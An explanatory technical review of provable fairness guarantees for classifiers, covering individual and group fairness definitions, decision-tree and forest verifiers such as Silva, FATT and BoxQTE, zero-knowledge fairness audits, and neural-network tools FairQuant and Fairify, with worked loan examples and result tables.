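# Provable fairness guarantees for classifiers and what each one certifies

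## What a fairness guarantee for a classifier states

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to a description of a person, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it", or "high risk of reoffending" or "low risk". Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers fitted by computer to past records, and those records can carry past discrimination into new decisions. A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. Deleting it from the data is not enough to prevent this, because other features, such as a postcode, often predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismiss this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

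Analysts usually assess a classifier's fairness by running it on a test set (records not used in training) and comparing its decisions across groups. A small body of work instead proves a statement about the classifier. A certificate is that statement together with its assumptions and, if it is statistical, its confidence level.

### Measuring fairness and proving it

A fairness measurement describes the records in one test set, and another test set may give a different result. Analysts usually report a fairness metric as a single number, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that this number is a noisy estimate from a finite sample. For example, if a test set of 1,000 people includes 100 from a minority, and half of those 100 get loans, the standard error of the minority's approval rate alone is five percentage points.

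Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, tested how much measured group fairness varies between samples from several datasets. They drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and measured its group fairness, repeating this 10,000 times. They also trained a classifier once and redrew only the 1,000 records used to measure it. The scores varied widely in both experiments. The second result is more awkward for auditors, because the same classifier scored well on some samples and badly on others.

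A bigger test set reduces the noise but still covers only the people in it, and thirty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish more than a billion possible applicants. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) note in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* that testing can find people who suffer discrimination but cannot show that there are none, and that representative test data are hardest to collect for minorities. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an audit as a search for a witness, such as two applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions, and verification as a proof that no witness exists in a stated domain.

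### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Their classifier M may randomize: it gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes. A metric d(x, y), between 0 and 1, expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. Individual fairness is then the condition

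D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D is the statistical distance between two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). If two applicants lie 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

Many classifiers in practice do not randomize. Two different fixed labels are at statistical distance 1, so the condition forces identical labels on any two people less than 1 apart. Work on such classifiers often replaces the graded metric with a similarity relation, a rule that settles which pairs of people count as similar. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, count a classifier C as fair on a person x when

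C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ similar to x.

Here x′ can be any possible person, whether or not they appear in a dataset. A local certificate establishes the guarantee for one person x, and a global certificate for every possible input.

A global certificate can be so strict that the only classifier that passes gives everybody the same decision. Suppose two people count as similar when their incomes are within $1,000 of each other. An applicant on $20,000 must then get the same decision as one on $21,000, who must get the same decision as one on $22,000, and so on. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by treating two people as similar only if they differ only in protected attributes. They can also limit the guarantee to part of the population, such as customers who earn more than $4,000 a month. But under this definition of similarity, a classifier that never reads the protected attributes passes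 automatically, even if it refuses everyone from certain postcodes.

The moral significance of the guarantee therefore depends largely on the choice of relation, which a proof cannot determine. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose the metric publicly, and they considered justifying the assumption that such a metric is available one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

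### Group fairness

Group fairness compares rates. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, A for the group (0 or 1) and Y = 1 for a good true outcome, such as repaying the loan. The simplest measure ignores the true outcome:

demographic parity gap = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, concerns only the people with a good outcome and requires equal true positive rates:

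Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates (Y = 0) as well as equal true positive rates (Y = 1). Certificates normally bound the difference between the groups' rates, because exact equality is unrealistic.

A classifier can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, suppose ten women and ten men apply for a loan. Everyone who earns at least $30,000 would repay it, and nobody else would.

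| Income | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6 | 2 |
| $30,000 | 2 | 4 |
| $40,000 | 2 | 4 |

The bank can lend to everyone at or above $30,000, or it can even out the numbers by raising the threshold for men to $40,000.

| | One threshold: $30,000 | Women $30,000, men $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who get the loan | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Men who get the loan | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.4 | 0 |
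| True positive rate, women and men | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Same decision at the same income | yes | no |

If people on the same income count as similar, the single threshold satisfies individual fairness but violates demographic parity. Separate thresholds equalize approval rates, but then a woman on $30,000 gets the loan and a man on $30,000 does not. The single threshold also satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor like this one when the groups repay at different rates. They also object that a bank can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

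Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest gap from parity an individually fair classifier can have equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest total, counted as probability moved times distance moved, needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the loan example, if the distance between two people is 0 when their incomes are equal and 1 otherwise, 40% of the women's distribution has to move, so no individually fair classifier can have a gap above 0.4. The single threshold has a gap of exactly 0.4.

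The group measures also conflict. When the groups' underlying repayment rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general have both equal error rates and equal predictive value (the share of accepted applicants who repay) across groups. A certificate for one measure is therefore not evidence that the classifier satisfies the others.

### Reading a certificate

Four questions separate the certificates in this field:

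1. What does the proof cover: one prediction, a model, a training procedure or a dataset?
2. For which inputs, or for which population, does it hold?
3. Under which assumptions?
4. Is the statement certain, or does it hold with a stated probability?

The scope of a fairness proof determines what the owner can change without needing a new proof. A certificate for one prediction doesn't cover the next customer's, so *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) issues a new one each time. A certificate for a model lasts until someone retrains the model. *Confidential-PROFITT* certifies how a company trained its decision tree, and *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) bounds the unfairness of every classifier that anyone might train on the released data.

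A group certificate is about rates, so it needs a population over which to measure them. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) replaced the test set with a population model, a short program that randomly generates imaginary applicants. In their example, a decision tree hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus their college's rank is more than −5. The tree does not use ethnicity as an input. The population model draws years of experience from a bell curve centered on 10 and college rank from one centered on 25, then adds 5 to the rank for minority applicants.

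The tool FairSquare bounds each group's hiring rate. It fills the region of hired applicants with non-overlapping boxes whose probability it can calculate, which gives a lower bound, and boxes in the region of rejected applicants give an upper bound. FairSquare adds boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio of the two groups' rates is high enough. The answer is certain for the imaginary population in the model, but the proof does not cover real minority applicants if they differ from the model.

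Jovanović and colleagues instead want a certificate that assumes nothing about the shape of the population and that a data owner can compute from a finite sample of real records. In exchange, the certificate holds only with probability 1 − ε. This probability refers to the drawing of the sample, not to the share of people who receive fair treatment. With ε = 0.05, an owner who repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples would get a false bound at most about one time in twenty.

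Even then, the guarantee depends on one assumption, that the people the classifier is later used on come from the same population as the sample. Ehyaei and colleagues relax this assumption by bounding unfairness over all populations within a chosen distance of the observed data, but they must assume that the recorded labels and protected attributes are entirely correct.

None of the four questions concerns accuracy, so a useless classifier can do well on all of them, and a certificate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies individual fairness, demographic parity and equalized odds.

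### Tools that recur

Many of the proofs concern decision trees. A tree makes one comparison after another (is the income at most $30,000? is the age at most 25?) until the person reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible people, and boxes are easy to reason about. A forest combines many trees, often by majority vote, and is much harder to analyse because the number of possible leaf combinations multiplies with every tree.

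Methods also differ in when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing acts on a trained model. Hardt and colleagues use post-processing. They apply a separate threshold to each group's existing scores, with some randomization where equalized odds requires it.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it certifies every true one. A certificate from an unsound verifier does not guarantee fairness. An incomplete verifier fails to certify some fair classifiers, but this is a less serious problem, and designers often accept it to make verification faster.

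Abstract interpretation, the basis of Ranzato and colleagues' verifier, is a common way to achieve soundness. It runs a program on a description of many inputs at once and accounts for every possible result. If a decision tree has a single split at $30,000, the description "income between $25,000 and $35,000" leaves both branches open. The description "income between $31,000 and $35,000" leaves only one open, which proves that everyone in that range gets the same label. Descriptions can lose information, however, which makes an analysis incomplete even though it is sound. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic alone gives anything from −1 to 1.

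Companies often refuse to show their models to outsiders, but they can publish a cryptographic commitment instead. This is a short string computed from the model. It is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning the company cannot later find a different model that matches it. The company, as prover, can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a customer or regulator that the committed model has some property, while revealing nothing else.

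Yadav and colleagues give the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest prover convinces an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means even a cheating verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. "Sound" and "complete" describe the exchange between prover and verifier here, whereas for a fairness verifier they describe the analysis.

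Cryptography does not make a classifier fairer. If a bank proves in zero knowledge that its secret model did well on 1,000 test records, the customer can trust that the result was calculated correctly, but the proof establishes only how the model did on those records.

### The datasets, and a count from 2023

The experiments keep returning to a few public datasets:

- Adult consists of US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
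- COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants in Florida, which journalists at ProPublica gathered for their 2016 article "Machine Bias"; the task is to predict reoffending.
- German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks.
- Health comes from the Heritage Health Prize, a contest on insurance claims, and the task is to predict a patient's Charlson index, a score of the risk of death.

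*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) dates the Adult and German Credit datasets to 1996 and 1994, so good results on them are weak evidence about a lender today.

Fairness guarantees for decision trees were scarce until recently. In the 2023 version of their paper, Jovanović and colleagues found only three works on fair trees with provable guarantees. They describe Ranzato and colleagues' method as certifying individual fairness in post-processing, *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) as certifying that predictions stay the same under changes to the data, and *Confidential-PROFITT* as in-processing with zero-knowledge proofs. The first description is slightly inaccurate, because Ranzato and colleagues also train fair trees in addition to verifying existing ones.

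The count covered only trees, as of 2023, and was narrow even within that scope. In 2016, FairSquare proved group fairness for some decision trees and disproved it for others. Its benchmark included trees with up to 44 nodes, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018). Calzavara and colleagues published a sound and complete analysis of tree ensembles in 2022. Later work includes *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* and *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), which ran a zero-knowledge fairness audit of an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3, on 10,000 records with 10 features. The proof took 42 seconds to generate and 2 seconds to check.

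## Decision trees: proving that similar people get the same decision

An applicant can be similar to infinitely many possible people, but a decision tree has only finitely many leaves, so a computer can check exactly whether all those people get the same decision. *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation*, the conference version of Ranzato, Urban and Zanella's 2021 paper, uses this fact in two ways. Their verifier, Silva, checks already-trained trees and forests. Their training method, FATT (Fairness-Aware Tree Training), produces new trees and uses Silva to score them, so it is an in-processing method.

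### Fairness as stability

Silva comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input, such as a piece of malware, to change its label. Write P(x) for the set of altered versions of x. A classifier C is stable on x if

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x).

If P(x) is the set of all people similar to x, stability on x is the same condition as individual fairness on x, so a program that verifies one also verifies the other. The same equivalence holds for neural networks, although they need different verifiers. The verification does not cover changes to the training data, which could produce a different tree.

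Neither condition depends on the correct label, so a tree can satisfy individual fairness for an applicant and still classify them incorrectly. Research on attacks often uses robustness instead, which requires the label to be correct as well as stable.

A proof for a broad similarity relation also covers every narrower one, so broad relations are harder to satisfy. For example, if a tree gives an applicant the same decision as everyone within four years of their age, it also gives them the same decision as everyone within two years.

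### How Silva checks a tree

Suppose a tree refuses a loan to anyone who earns at most $30,000 and to anyone who earns more but is 25 or younger, and grants it to everyone else. Two people count as similar if their incomes are within $2,000 and their ages within four years. For an applicant aged 40 who earns $34,000, the similar people fall in a box with incomes from $32,000 to $36,000 and ages from 36 to 44.

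For each leaf, Silva collects the constraints on the path from the root and tests whether anyone in the box can meet them all. In this example, nobody in the box has a low enough income for the first leaf or is young enough for the second. Only the leaf that grants the loan is reachable, which proves that the tree is fair to this applicant. If the applicant were 28, the box would include people aged 24, and two leaves with different labels would be reachable.

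This test is exact because every leaf is also a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature. Silva is therefore complete as well as sound whenever the set of similar people is a box. For other shapes, it may only be sound. For example, if similarity limited the sum of the differences in income and savings, the similar people would form a diamond. A box around that diamond also includes people in its corners who are not similar, and one of them might reach a leaf that no similar person can.

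Checking a forest's trees separately loses information. One similar person may reach a certain leaf in the first tree, and another may reach a certain leaf in the second, even though nobody reaches both. Silva avoids this by stacking the trees, so that every leaf of the first tree becomes the root of a copy of the second, and so on. Each full path through the stack combines the constraints for reaching one leaf in every tree, and those leaves determine the forest's vote.

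The stack can become enormous, because even three trees with ten leaves each give up to 1,000 paths. Silva explores the most promising branches first and stops once it finds two people in the box with different labels. It also runs a fast, less precise analysis at each branching point and skips everything below if only one label is possible there. If time runs out, Silva returns every label it could not exclude, so the answer is still sound.

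### Why categories need an extra constraint

Decision-tree programs usually turn a category into numbers by one-hot encoding, which gives each value its own column. If race has two values, white and black, a white person becomes (white = 1, black = 0) and a black person becomes (white = 0, black = 1). A box that covers both people lets each column range from 0 to 1, so it also contains (0, 0), which cannot represent anyone under this encoding.

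Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forest of two trees. The first gives label 1 if white = 1 and label 2 otherwise. The second gives label 2 if black = 1 and label 1 otherwise. Both trees give a white person label 1. Silva reports that the forest is unfair to white people because the trees disagree and the vote is tied when white = 0 and black = 0, a combination no person can have.

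The example is slightly flawed, because this forest is unfair if colour should not matter. Both trees give a black person label 2. Swapping the labels in the second tree and adding a third tree that always gives label 1 would produce a genuine false alarm. Every real person would then get label 1 by two votes to one, but (0, 0) would get label 2.

Adding two constraints for each category fixes this. Every column must be exactly 0 or 1, and the columns must sum to 1. These constraints leave only real categories, so Silva no longer raises the false alarm.

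### Four similarity relations

The experiments use four relations, which Ranzato and colleagues took from earlier work on neural networks:

- NOISE allows chosen numerical features to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations and requires everything else to match. In Adult this makes people similar if their ages differ by at most 3.95 years.
- CAT allows only chosen categories to differ: sex in Adult and German Credit, race in COMPAS, and sex and age group in Health.
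- NOISE-CAT is the union of the two, so a classifier must satisfy both NOISE and CAT to be fair to someone.
- The conditional relation sets different tolerances for different people. In Adult, two people aged 37 or under are similar if their ages are within 2.63 years, and two people over 37 if they are within 5.26 years.

Under the conditional relation, a 37-year-old and a 38-year-old never count as similar, because they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. A lender could therefore treat them differently without violating the relation.

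The records in the fifth dataset, Communities and Crime, describe US communities instead of people. The task is to predict whether a community has more violent crime than the median. Under CAT, similar communities may be in different states.

### FATT: breeding fair trees

The standard algorithm for training trees, CART, adds one split at a time and picks whichever best separates the labels at that point. It takes no account of fairness. FATT instead searches for a tree t with a high value of

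0.9 × accuracy(t) + 0.1 × fairness(t),

where fairness is the share of people in the training set for whom Silva proves that t is fair. With these weights, one percentage point of accuracy is worth nine points of fairness. The formula sets no minimum for fairness, so FATT does not guarantee any particular level in advance.

The search uses Meta-Silvae, a genetic algorithm that Ranzato and Zanella designed to make trees robust against attacks (*Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, 2021). FATT keeps a population of 32 trees. The best one passes unchanged into the next generation. To create each of the others, the algorithm picks two parents, favoring trees with higher scores, and replaces a random branch of one with a random branch of the other. It then removes any branch that no training record reaches. Sometimes it also mutates the new tree by splitting a leaf or pruning a branch.

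When Meta-Silvae splits a leaf, it scores the whole tree for each candidate split, because a branch can be stable even when the whole tree is not. This is slow, so the program limits how many candidates it tries at once. FATT ran for 10 generations on Crime and German Credit and for 100 on the other datasets. Ranzato and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported medians. They used single trees because they found no significant benefit from combining them into forests.

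### Results against random forests

The comparison was with random forests, in which each tree trains independently on a random subset of the features. The table gives percentages on the test sets, with fairness measured under NOISE-CAT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so a classifier that gives everyone the same label scores 50%.

| Dataset | Accuracy: forest / FATT | Balanced accuracy: forest / FATT | Fairness: forest / FATT | Leaves in FATT tree |
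|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.76 / 80.84 | 70.29 / 61.86 | 77.50 / 95.21 | 43 |
| COMPAS | 66.57 / 64.11 | 66.24 / 63.83 | 30.87 / 85.98 | 75 |
| Crime | 80.95 / 79.45 | 80.98 / 79.43 | 32.08 / 75.19 | 11 |
| German Credit | 76.50 / 72.00 | 63.62 / 52.54 | 90.00 / 99.50 | 2 |
| Health | 85.29 / 77.87 | 83.27 / 73.59 | 2.91 / 97.03 | 84 |
| Average | 78.41 / 74.85 | 72.88 / 66.25 | 46.67 / 90.58 | 43 |

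On average, FATT nearly doubles the share of people with a fairness proof, but lowers accuracy by 3.6 points and balanced accuracy by 6.6 points. Its trees are also much easier to verify than the forests, one of which (Health) has more than 2.5 million leaves. Silva takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per person on FATT's trees, compared with about two seconds per community on the Crime forest under NOISE-CAT.

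The Crime forest scores 32.08% under NOISE-CAT but 31.83% under NOISE. These figures cannot both be right if Silva completed every check, because NOISE-CAT is the broader relation and so cannot be easier to satisfy. The difference is one of the 399 test communities, so a single timeout might explain it.

The Health forest's poor result of 2.91% is largely due to the choice of relation. CAT requires the same prediction for patients in different age groups, but the task is to predict their risk of death, and many people would want a doctor to take age into account. FATT also loses the most accuracy on Health.

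Nearly half of FATT's average fairness gain over ordinary single trees came from limiting tree size. Ordinary CART trees averaged 77.65% accuracy and 52.32% fairness, with 572 leaves. Ranzato and colleagues retrained them with the same maximum depth and minimum number of records per leaf as the FATT trees. These smaller trees reached 76.77% accuracy and 70.00% fairness, although their training did not use a fairness score.

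On Adult, the smaller CART tree was 84.77% accurate and 87.46% fair, so it scores higher than the FATT tree on FATT's own formula (85.0 against 82.3). It also scores higher on Health (83.4 against 79.8). These are test results and FATT's genetic search optimizes on training data, but both test sets are large, so the search probably missed better trees.

### Constant classifiers and proxies

Ranzato and colleagues point out that a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label, would be perfectly fair and 75.4% accurate on Adult, because about three quarters of the people in it earn less than $50,000. When Ranzato and Zanella put all the weight on stability and none on accuracy, their algorithm always produced a constant classifier.

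The German Credit tree comes close to giving everyone the same decision. It has two leaves, so it makes a single comparison. Its 72% accuracy means it is right for 144 of the 200 people in the test set, only two more than if it called every customer a good risk. Its balanced accuracy of 52.54% implies that it identifies only about 4 of the 58 bad risks. A bank would have little use for this tree, so its 99.50% fairness score is weak evidence for the method.

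The Adult tree is more useful, but its figures imply that it correctly identifies only about a quarter of the people who earn over $50,000, whereas the random forest identifies nearly half. The results on COMPAS and Crime are the most convincing because fairness rises by more than 40 points while balanced accuracy falls by less than three points.

CAT can also miss discrimination through proxies. FATT's trees score 100% under CAT on four datasets and 99.99% on Health, but a tree passes CAT automatically if it never uses the protected category. In Adult, that category is sex, but the dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife. A tree could refuse loans to wives and grant them to husbands, and the proof that it passes would still be correct, because CAT changes only the entry for sex and so compares each wife with a man whose record also says "wife".

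NOISE does not solve this, since it only allows small numerical differences. A relation that also let the proxies vary would catch the problem, but someone would have to decide which features are proxies and which are legitimate grounds for a decision.

### From tested people to all possible people

FATT's average of 90.58% is a share of the people in the test sets, and each proof is only a local certificate. Calzavara and colleagues call local fairness "a rather weak property". A bank could partly address this weakness by running Silva on each new applicant, which takes almost no time for a small tree, but it would still not know in advance which applicants the tree treats unfairly.

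The global method of Calzavara and colleagues analyzes the structure of the forest instead of using a test set. It first finds a set of boxes containing everyone whose decision could change if only their protected attributes changed. The boxes may also include people whose decision could not change this way, but anyone outside them is certain to get the same decision.

The second step describes the safe region in short rules that a person can read. Suppose there are two features and two boxes:

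- Box 1: x₁ from 1 to 5 and x₂ from 3 to 8.
- Box 2: x₁ from 4 to 7 and x₂ from 2 to 6.

The rule "x₁ > 7" avoids both boxes, so the algorithm keeps it. The rule "x₁ > 5" avoids the first box but overlaps the second, so the algorithm tries adding another condition and finds that "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both. The rules grow by one condition in each round. Stopping early is safe, because every rule found so far is still correct. If the algorithm runs to the end, the rules cover everything outside the boxes, which is the only sense in which the method is complete. If the boxes from the first step are too large, the rules miss some people whom the forest treats fairly.

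Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of 5 to 13 trees, up to six levels deep, with sex as the protected attribute. They measured how many people in the test set and how many of 100,000 randomly generated records fell inside the boxes.

| Dataset | Test people possibly treated unfairly | Random records possibly treated unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3–1.4% | 11–35% |
| German Credit | 23–38% | 35–49% |
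| Health | 0.8–2.0% | 3–26% |

On the Adult dataset, a local check of the test set would have found almost no discrimination in forests that may discriminate across a large part of the input space. However, many of the random records describe unlikely people, so the higher figures do not predict how many real applicants the forests would discriminate against.

For the largest forests, six rounds took about 13 seconds on Health, 5 minutes on German Credit and 30 minutes on Adult. Ten rules covered around 90% of the people in the Adult and Health test sets. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the forest, and these forests were far smaller than those Ranzato and colleagues checked locally.

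### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

A yes-or-no answer is often uninformative, because a single unfair case is enough for a "no". Calzavara and colleagues cite an earlier verifier that certified only two of 40 models for this reason. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, instead calculate what share of all possible inputs a forest treats fairly.

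BoxQTE is a tool that divides the inputs into boxes, each defined by choosing one leaf from each tree. Some boxes may be empty, but together they cover every input without overlapping, and everyone in a box gets the same prediction. BoxQTE uses a constraint solver to find pairs of boxes with different predictions where changing a protected attribute can move a person from the first to the second. It then works out which part of each first box is affected and adds up the volumes of these parts.

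The user can stop BoxQTE at any time and still get a guaranteed range. If it has checked boxes covering 90% of the input space and found 2% of the space to be unfair, the fair share must be between 88% and 98%, depending on the unchecked 10%.

BoxQTE can also allow small differences in the other features. Unfair cases are then unavoidable wherever a decision depends on a continuous feature such as income, because two people just on either side of a threshold get different labels. An optional setting therefore excludes people whom the model classifies with low confidence.

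Zhao and colleagues tested forests of 50 trees, each three levels deep, trained with XGBoost. BoxQTE gave an exact answer in all 25 experiments within the ten-minute limit, averaging 131 seconds. Three versions of a method adapted from neural networks finished 5, 9 and 6 of the 25.

When the people compared could differ only in the protected attribute, the share of fair cases was 97.81% for sex in German Credit and 91.83% for age in a dataset on a Portuguese bank's marketing. For age in German Credit it was 99.96%, yet BoxQTE could generate 999,987 unfair cases in about half a minute. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

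On Adult, the fair share was exactly 100% for both sex and race. BoxQTE established this in less than 0.1 seconds, which suggests that the forest had no splits on either feature. As with CAT, the result does not rule out proxies.

These shares also give every combination of feature values equal weight, however rare it is among real people. Searches for individual unfair cases have a similar weakness, because earlier methods often found examples unlike anyone in the training data. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to cases close to that data.

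Larger forests remain difficult to verify. Fifty trees with eight leaves each allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations of leaves, although no input can reach most of them. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies whether changing chosen features can ever change the output. Even this yes-or-no question is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every forest.

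In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) present XCount, a tool that gives up exactness for speed. The thresholds in a forest divide the input space into cells, and XCount estimates how many cells are sensitive, meaning that changing only the protected features can shift the forest's numerical output by more than a chosen amount. In the experiments, the estimate was within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. This probability comes from XCount's random sampling of cells, not from a sample of people.

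XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, which had up to 100 trees each, while the best existing counting program solved 721. The problems mainly tested speed, since Naik and colleagues usually picked eight "protected" features at random and some datasets contained images. A count of zero would not prove individual fairness either, because a shift smaller than the chosen amount can still turn an approval into a refusal.

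## Neural networks: proving individual fairness after or during training

A neural network, which has no ready-made boxes like the leaves of a decision tree, passes a person's features through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive otherwise. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each can give a different formula for the output.

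A network with one neuron is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its output is

ReLU(x + 0.5s) − 1,

where x is between 0 and 2, the protected attribute s is 0 or 1, and the decision is favourable when the output is at least 0. People with s = 0 need an x of at least 1, while people with s = 1 need only 0.5. Two people who differ only in s therefore get the same decision when x is below 0.5 (a refusal) or at least 1 (an acceptance), and different decisions in between. If every value of x is equally common, the network treats 75% of people fairly.

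### How FairQuant checks a network

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses abstract interpretation to prove this kind of percentage for much larger networks. Two people count as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute s. The FairQuant tool takes a box of possible people and runs the network on the whole box twice, once with s = 0 and once with s = 1. Each run gives a range that is guaranteed to contain every output.

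If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the network is fair to everyone in the box. If they lie on opposite sides, it is unfair to everyone in the box. In all other cases the box is undecided, so FairQuant cuts it in half and tries again. On the one-neuron network, this works as follows:

| Values of x | Output if s = 0 | Output if s = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | undecided |
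| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | fair: all accepted |
| 0 to just under 1 | −1 to just under 0 | −0.5 to just under 0.5 | undecided |
| 0 to just under 0.5 | −1 to just under −0.5 | −0.5 to just under 0 | fair: all refused |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | −0.5 to just under 0 | 0 to just under 0.5 | unfair |

The fair boxes cover 50% and 25% of the input space, which adds up to the 75% found by hand. If FairQuant had stopped after the first cut, it would have reported that at least 50% of people get fair treatment, which is also correct. The ranges include every possible output, so the certified share is always a lower bound on the true share.

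The ranges in this example are exact because the neuron is always active. Larger networks introduce two kinds of error. One is the problem with x − x, where interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities depending on the same input. FairQuant reduces this error with symbolic intervals, which bound each neuron by formulas in the input features instead of by two numbers, so x − x cancels to 0.

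The other error arises when a neuron is active for some people in the box and inactive for others. No single straight line then matches ReLU, so FairQuant encloses it between two parallel lines. For example, if z runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Smaller boxes produce fewer of these mixed neurons, so the ranges get tighter with each cut.

FairQuant splits the range of whichever feature could affect the output most. In a hiring example from Kim and colleagues, each point of an interview score can change the output by up to 0.6, and each year of experience by up to 0.24. Scores run from 1 to 5 and experience from 0 to 5 years, so scores can change the output by up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and experience by up to 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. FairQuant therefore splits the range of interview scores first.

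FairQuant gives up on a box after 20 cuts, when the box covers about a millionth of the input space. After 15 cuts, it also tests up to ten random people from the box. If the network treats any of them unfairly, FairQuant stops cutting the box and counts all of it as undecided.

Verifiers for robustness against attacks are poorly suited to proving global fairness. They check that everyone near one given person gets the same label, whereas a global fairness proof has to cover every starting point. Widening the neighborhood to the whole input space would require the same label for everybody, so only a constant classifier could pass. Kim and colleagues also ran α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on two joined copies of a network. It found unfair cases within seconds but could not measure how common they were.

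### Results against Fairify

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) had already addressed the same question with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The constraints describe two people who differ only in protected attributes and get different decisions from the same network. If no such pair exists, the network is globally fair. Users can also allow small differences in other features, or limit the check to part of the population, such as people who work in sales for more than 50 hours a week.

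The solver alone settled only one of 25 networks when given 30 hours for each. To make the problem easier to solve, Fairify first splits the input space into pieces and, for each piece, removes the neurons that are provably inactive throughout it. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that were never active in a simulation with 1,000 random inputs and whose values were small. This step can change the network's decisions, so the proof then covers only the reduced network, and the owner would have to use that network in place of the original for the guarantee to apply.

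With a limit of 30 minutes per network, Fairify found unfair cases in 19 of the 25 networks, left the other six undecided, and proved none fair.

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on these 25 networks and on seven more networks of up to 10,000 neurons that they trained on COMPAS. "Bank" in the table is the Portuguese marketing dataset.

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's running time |
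|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 seconds |

FairQuant certified a larger share of the input space than Fairify for all 32 networks. It also found unfair cases in every network, so none is globally fair, and a yes-or-no verdict would hide large differences in the certified share. For one German Credit network with over 435 trillion possible inputs, Fairify found 194 unfair cases and certified 3% of the input space, while FairQuant certified 58%.

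FairQuant's most impressive results are on COMPAS, where it left nothing undecided, so its percentages are exact. It took less than two minutes on a network with 10,000 neurons. However, COMPAS has only six features, and the number of features seems to matter more than the number of neurons. On an Adult network with 128 neurons and 13 features, FairQuant took four minutes and still left 81% of the input space undecided, because twenty cuts had to be spread across 12 unprotected features.

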